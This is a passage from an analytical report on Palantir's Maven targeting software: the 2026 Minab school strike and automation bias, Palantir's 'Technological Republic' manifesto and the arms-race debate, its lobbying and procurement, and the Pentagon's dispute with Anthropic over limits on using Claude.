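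The March and September reports can be reconciled. The label was wrong years before Maven used it, so the original error was human. But a recommendation from Maven may have made the old entry look recently checked when nobody had checked it. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes too far, because the article describes three failures that compounded one another, and AI is only one of them. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

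Most of this detail comes from unnamed people describing an inquiry that the public cannot read. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. More than 120 days later, there was still no final accounting. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release them. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry by 23 October, and it does not appear to have done so after the vote on 3 November.

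### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and check it too little. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, fears it could turn human approval of targets into "a mere formality". Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, links the danger to speed, since people with less time to review a recommendation are more likely to accept it.

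The bias can make someone act on a bad recommendation or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Both may have happened in Minab. Maven recommended the site, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. If so, they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, when the software may never have checked it.

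CNN's reporting points to a different cause. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had, for "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. Overriding a warning to save time is different from trusting a machine too much. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in different software from Maven, or if different people saw them. But they call for different remedies, because better training and design might reduce automation bias, while a commander who skips checks to meet a deadline needs a different deadline or a rule against skipping them.

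International law does not excuse either failure. Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the strike violated the laws of war and was no "blameless mistake", because armed forces must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. War crimes normally require some guilty state of mind, which is hard to prove when everyone involved believed a database. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, an analysis from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues that gross failures to verify a target can serve as evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. On that argument, relying on software without checking it could worsen a commander's legal position.

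*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article by Brian Hudson for Foreign Policy In Focus, also objects that no rule requires the military to pause, undergo an independent audit and give a public accounting after grave civilian harm. The Minab inquiry supports this objection, because the military struck thousands more targets with the same system while investigators were still working, and the public has yet to see their findings.

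### What Palantir and others reply

Palantir usually answers that people make the decisions. Louis Mosley, who heads the company in Britain, says that militaries, not the vendor, are responsible for how they use Maven in targeting, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. No published account contradicts him. Human approval answers the objection that Maven is an autonomous weapon, but critics who allege automation bias already assume that a person approved the strike. They question how well that person could judge it.

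A better defence is that the fault lay in the Pentagon's own process. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in them, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. A lot of evidence supports this defence. Palantir didn't write the database entry, lose the analyst's note or cut the civilian-harm team. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target, and it remains unclear whether Central Command used it. Even Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven before Palantir's version existed, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

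Still, Palantir sells Maven as a way to bring many sources together, and this source's weaknesses had been public since 2020. A company carrying out human-rights due diligence could have foreseen that its software would rank targets using stale entries. Whether Palantir contributed to the harm under the UN Guiding Principles would depend partly on what the screen showed. The company has a strong case if Maven prominently displayed the age of the intelligence and staff ignored it, but if the recommendation hid the age, the design helped to mislead them. That information is presumably in the unpublished inquiry.

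Palantir changed Maven after the strike. The company told Bloomberg that the system can now "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The change shows that such a check was feasible, and it fits poorly with the claim that finding flaws in intelligence is not Palantir's job. It does not prove that the earlier version was defective, since engineers often improve a product after an accident that was not their fault. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was describing a new focus on civilian protection at the company.

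The idea behind the pitch is sensible. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare the target database with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Software can do this for 13,000 targets, and the signs of a school in Minab had been visible from space since 2018. However, if CNN's sources are right, officials had already ignored alerts about old intelligence. A new alert will save lives only if someone has the time and authority to take a target off the list.

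*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by the Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced civilian harm. It compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to figures from the Intercept's article given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). That is an increase from about 39 to about 52 deaths per 100 strikes.

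These numbers cannot prove that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. This early version of Maven recognised objects in video, and Google was still the technology partner at the start, so the numbers are weak evidence about Palantir's current product. The comparison is more useful against those who promise that AI targeting spares civilians, because they have published no better evidence. The Pentagon could resolve much of this uncertainty by releasing a list of AI-assisted strikes with its estimates of civilian deaths.

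### The contrast with Gaza

Critics often mention Minab together with Gaza, but the evidence about Palantir is much thinner for Gaza. The Israeli army has said it uses Gospel to produce targets faster. In January 2024, Palantir agreed a partnership with Israel's defence ministry to support what the company called war-related missions.

The most serious claims come from an April 2024 report by two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The 20 seconds, unlike the 86 seconds in Iran, refers to the time a person spent on a decision, so if the account is true, it is much stronger evidence that approval was a formality. The Israeli army disputes the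 account and says its systems are tools to help analysts, who must verify each target independently.

Palantir denies any part in Lavender or Gospel. The Guardian's reporting gives that denial some support, since it found that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, developed Lavender. But the terms of Palantir's partnership with the Israeli army are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what its software does for the army.

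## The 2026 manifesto and Palantir's ties to governments

Palantir mostly responds to criticism over ICE and Minab by saying that its customers make the decisions. In April 2026 it took a more political line and told governments and engineers what they ought to do, in 22 points posted on X under the title *The Technological Republic, in brief*. The points come from a 2025 book by Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* that the post had 32 million views within days.

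### The case for building AI weapons

Some of the points concern religion, public-sector pay or the private lives of politicians. Those about weapons add up to an argument:

- Free societies need hard power to prevail, and in this century hard power "will be built on software".
- Rivals will build AI weapons whatever democracies do, and "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates".
- Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making it look too costly, will soon rest on AI instead of nuclear weapons.
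- Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" to the United States, so its engineers must help to defend the country and build what its soldiers ask for.
- Therefore, American engineers should build AI weapons without delay.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, states outright the urgency that the manifesto only implies. In March he told reporters that the United States had "lost deterrence" and had to retool its defence industry, according to Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has ‘lost deterrence’* (2026). Sankar blames regulation and bureaucracy for the West's position against China, as Toh and Ayoub note in *The Business of Military AI* (2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York.

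The claim about rivals is plausible, since China and Russia are both developing military AI. The claim about deterrence is weaker. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side knows roughly what the other has. A state can't show a rival its targeting software without helping the rival defeat it, and the manifesto proposes no solution. Sankar's claim is also hard to test, because when no war breaks out, nobody can be sure deterrence was the reason.

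The conclusion is also too broad. "AI weapons" could mean a program that spots incoming drones or one that kills people without anyone's approval. Someone could accept every premise and still refuse to build the second kind.

### What the critics answer

Critics respond that an arms race can make every side less safe. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows how. Suppose the United States and a rival each decide whether to build AI weapons, and each ranks the possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

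| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 3, rival 3 | US 1, rival 4 |
| **US builds** | US 4, rival 1 | US 2, rival 2 |

Building is better for the United States whatever the rival does. The United States gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival builds. The rival reasons in the same way, so both build and get 2, although both would have got 3 if both had held back.

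If the world resembles this model, Palantir is right that holding back alone is a mistake, and its critics are right that the race leaves both sides worse off than a shared limit would. To reach that limit, the two states need an agreement that each can verify the other is keeping. None of Palantir's 22 points mentions such an agreement. But the critics face the difficulty that inspectors can count missiles far more easily than they can establish what software a drone is running.

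A race can also lower safety standards at home. Toh and Ayoub found that fear of falling behind was driving an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of 268 major weapons systems. Rushing weapons in this way may not even deter anyone. The AI-powered drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine fell short of their advertised range and could be defeated by fairly basic jamming.

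Another objection is that Palantir profits from the threat it describes. In a blog post that borrows the manifesto's title, Ben Werdmuller argues that rearming Germany and Japan, as Karp wants, would raise tensions and earn the company more money. Palantir's Pentagon revenue grew by 54% in a typical year between 2016 and 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub. The warning may still be true, but Palantir's financial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people who have nothing to sell. Palantir also funds some of the discussion through its foundation, which publishes a journal. In the first issue, an adviser to Karp called AI "the pivotal technology in U.S.-China competition".

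The word "theatrical" has also led critics to accuse Palantir of treating democratic debate as an obstacle. They are half right, because Palantir mocks debate about whether to develop the weapons but accepts debate about whether to go to war. Elsewhere in the manifesto, it says the country should be able to keep debating "the appropriateness of military action abroad" and should consider universal national service, so that everyone shares the risk of the next war. Voters have a right to decide both questions, and Palantir's defence of its ICE work depends on voters deciding policy.

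Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, gave the manifesto its harshest label, "technofascist". He saw it as a call for a world in which an authoritarian United States dominates and tech surveillance companies are in control. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported his comments in *Palantir: Why its political manifesto is causing a stir* (2026). Common Dreams reported scholars' alarm at authoritarian dominance and at the promotion of AI weapons and mandatory national service.

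The passages on culture fit Mudde's reading best. Palantir writes in the manifesto that some cultures have proved "regressive and harmful", and it urges resistance to "a vacant and hollow pluralism". People facing deportation have good reason to worry when the company that supplies ICE ranks cultures. But Palantir does not propose to end elections, ban parties or silence the press, and it complains of intolerance towards religious belief. The word "fascist" describes where Mudde thinks these ideas lead more than what Palantir proposes.

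### If rivals do not hold back

These objections do not refute Palantir's best argument, which is that if only one side shows restraint, that side may lose, and its citizens may lose their freedoms too.

The history of biological weapons gives this some support. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty against such weapons but secretly expanded its own programme. Still, the United States had other ways to deter a biological attack, including nuclear weapons. The danger of holding back alone depends on which weapon a state gives up and what it keeps. That is a reason to decide weapon by weapon, which requires the kind of debate that Palantir calls theatrical.

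The same reasoning applies to companies. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven did not stop the work, because Palantir took its place. But that doesn't make all such work right, or mean that a supplier who stays should accept every use of its product.

### Hiring, lobbying and prices

The entanglement objection is that Palantir is too close to the officials it needs to persuade. The best record of its hiring is *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation*, which the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published in February 2025. The group found that Palantir had hired people from the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress, including officials from the Obama and Trump administrations.

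It also named six people who had moved between Palantir and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or jobs close to it. That office now manages the Maven Smart System. Greg Little, one of the first officials to run it, joined Palantir in 2023. Joseph Larson left Palantir for the Pentagon, where he became deputy chief of Project Maven. Two months after he left the Pentagon in 2019, the press reported that Palantir had won a Maven contract.

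The timing looks bad, but the group presents no evidence that Larson or anyone else steered a contract to Palantir. Few people understand both military data and modern software, so some movement between the military and software companies is natural. The danger is that an official who hopes to work for Palantir one day has a reason to treat the company leniently.

In 2025 the government made Sankar and three other technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, where they advise on AI while keeping their company jobs. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub reply that the executives' advice could still increase demand for what their companies sell.

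Palantir's yearly lobbying spending rose from about $1 million in 2016 to nearly $5.8 million in 2024, according to the Tech Transparency Project. Toh and Ayoub put the 2025 figure at $4.4 million. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor, spent $11.7 million that year. But Lockheed earned $76 billion from defence contracts in fiscal 2025 and Palantir $903 million, so Palantir spent about 30 times as much on lobbying per dollar of defence revenue. Some of that lobbying concerned other business, such as AI regulation.

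Toh and Ayoub also worry about prices. Under a 1962 law, suppliers must certify their costs on large contracts that lack competition. Congress exempted commercial products, on the theory that ordinary customers keep prices down, and in the 1990s extended the exemption to military products "of a type" that the public buys. The Pentagon has used this exemption for Maven licences. Businesses buy similar software from Palantir to manage supply chains. They don't need it to handle classified information or choose targets, so the prices they pay are a poor guide to what Maven should cost.

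The Army's decision to combine 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years matters far more than Palantir's share of spending under the Pentagon's fast-track method for buying commercial technology. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that Palantir received 40% of the unclassified spending under that method in fiscal 2025, but this was only $27 million.

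### Maven's permanent budget

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the strike on the school in Minab, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the contract's ceiling had risen from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested more than $1.5 billion to give more staff access.

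Feinberg wanted the change to take effect by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met the deadline. More than 100,000 personnel were using the system by then (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

There is a good administrative reason for the change. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that the military services had not organised formal training for Maven because it wasn't a program of record. If staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's recommendations, as Bloomberg's sources say, better training would be welcome.

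Even with a permanent budget for Maven, the Pentagon could in principle replace Palantir with another company to run the system. But that becomes harder as Maven replaces the military's other tools, a trend Croxton (2026) describes in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the military's main command platform, "that would lock them in for a decade".

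Feinberg's memo of 4 August, titled "Funding Palantir", is harder to defend. He told officials to find up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 2027. He praised the company's help in understanding delays in munitions production, but did not say what the services were or which budget would pay for them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026). An official called such memos "standard practice" across many companies, but declined to give another example. There may be a proper contract behind the sum, but until the Pentagon identifies one, outsiders can't tell what it is buying or whether a competitor could have supplied it.

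### What happened to Anthropic

The Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude in Maven, but Anthropic's terms ruled out using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused the day before, according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

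In March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government more often gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Hegseth issued two designations under different laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", in the words of *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026), and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

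Law360 reported that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision. Anthropic warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) still expected the full court to take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

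The Pentagon has a serious argument. Commanders need to know that software will work during an operation, and the appeals court's majority feared that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful operations the military carries out. But the Pentagon could have bought another model. Instead it labelled Anthropic a security risk, which also warned every other supplier against setting limits.

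Karp's general position is close to the Pentagon's. In the manifesto, he and Zamiska argue that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that it should do the same with software. Sankar was conciliatory about the dispute itself. He said it was in the national interest for AI companies to work with the Pentagon, and he hoped the two sides could "find a way to resolve it".

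The case complicates the argument that Palantir could make demands of its government customers. The company turned down work for ICE's deportation branch during Trump's first term without any comparable punishment, but refusing a new contract is safer than restricting software that an agency already uses. If Palantir tried to restrict Maven now, it could risk a large part of its business.

Yet Palantir would be much harder to replace than Anthropic was. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven's users now had models from OpenAI and xAI instead of Claude. He also called relying on a single model a mistake, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon should worry about relying on a single company for the platform that connects those models to its data.

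### Karp after the midterms

Republicans lost heavily in the November 2026 midterm elections. Eight days later, Politico published an interview in which Karp said "I've been a Democrat my whole life" and called Palantir's products "essentially progressive", as quoted in Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026). Palantir had just hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser ahead of possible congressional investigations.

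Karp's political record is mixed. He backed Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, according to the Tech Transparency Project, but Zhang (2026) reports in *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is "Progressive" Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto* that he also gave $1 million that year to MAGA Inc., a fundraising committee that supports Trump. *Alex Karp's post-election damage control* (Bellack, 2026), a hostile commentary, collects his later praise for Trump and his claim that Palantir was the first "completely anti-woke" company. Karp told Politico that he gave equally to both parties but that there were things he would not disclose, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

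A large government contractor benefits from being on good terms with both parties, and the timing suggests this was one reason for the interview. Karp's party loyalty matters less than his remark that Trump's approach to deportations "kinda went too far" (Hilden, 2026, *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem*). Palantir supplied ICE with software during those deportations. If its chief executive thinks they went too far, the UN Guiding Principles require the company to use its leverage to change how ICE operates, or explain why it can't.

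### Secrecy and dependence in Europe

European customers have another worry, because they depend on a company with close ties to a foreign government. Deutsche Welle reported that police in the German states of Hesse and Bavaria use modified versions of Palantir's software, and that the Netherlands and Greece used Foundry to track COVID-19. Mudde said the manifesto disqualified Palantir as a business partner and urged Europe to stop any new cooperation.

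Such deals can be hard to discuss in public. In Switzerland, the magazine Republik reported on Palantir's long and largely unsuccessful efforts to win federal contracts, and on a Swiss army assessment that warned of possible American access to Swiss data. Palantir sued in Zurich to make the magazine print the company's replies, and in June 2026 the court rejected 22 of its 23 claims.

Palantir clearly lost, but this doesn't prove that everything in the articles was correct, because a Swiss court can rule on a right of reply without deciding whose version of the facts is true. A company is entitled to use that law, but a lawsuit costs a small magazine far more, relative to its means, than it costs Palantir, and this may make other editors more cautious.

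Palantir tells Europeans, as it tells Americans, that customers control their own data. If a government runs the software on its own servers and holds the encryption keys, this addresses much of the concern about American access. The remaining concern is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data that an American technology provider controls, even on servers abroad. Whether Palantir controls any of a customer's data in this sense depends on the details of each installation, which the public rarely sees.

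A police force that owns all its records can still be locked in if it cannot work without the software that connects them. Governments can reduce this risk by setting conditions early and reopening contracts to competition. Bavaria uses a stripped-down version of Gotham, designed to meet German data-protection standards. North Rhine-Westphalia, whose contract was due to expire in October 2026, invited bids from Palantir and its competitors.

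In September 2026, European unions and rights groups asked governments to end their contracts with Palantir. Doing so would end the governments' dependence on the company, but it would do less to limit surveillance, because a European supplier could link the same records and let police run the same searches.
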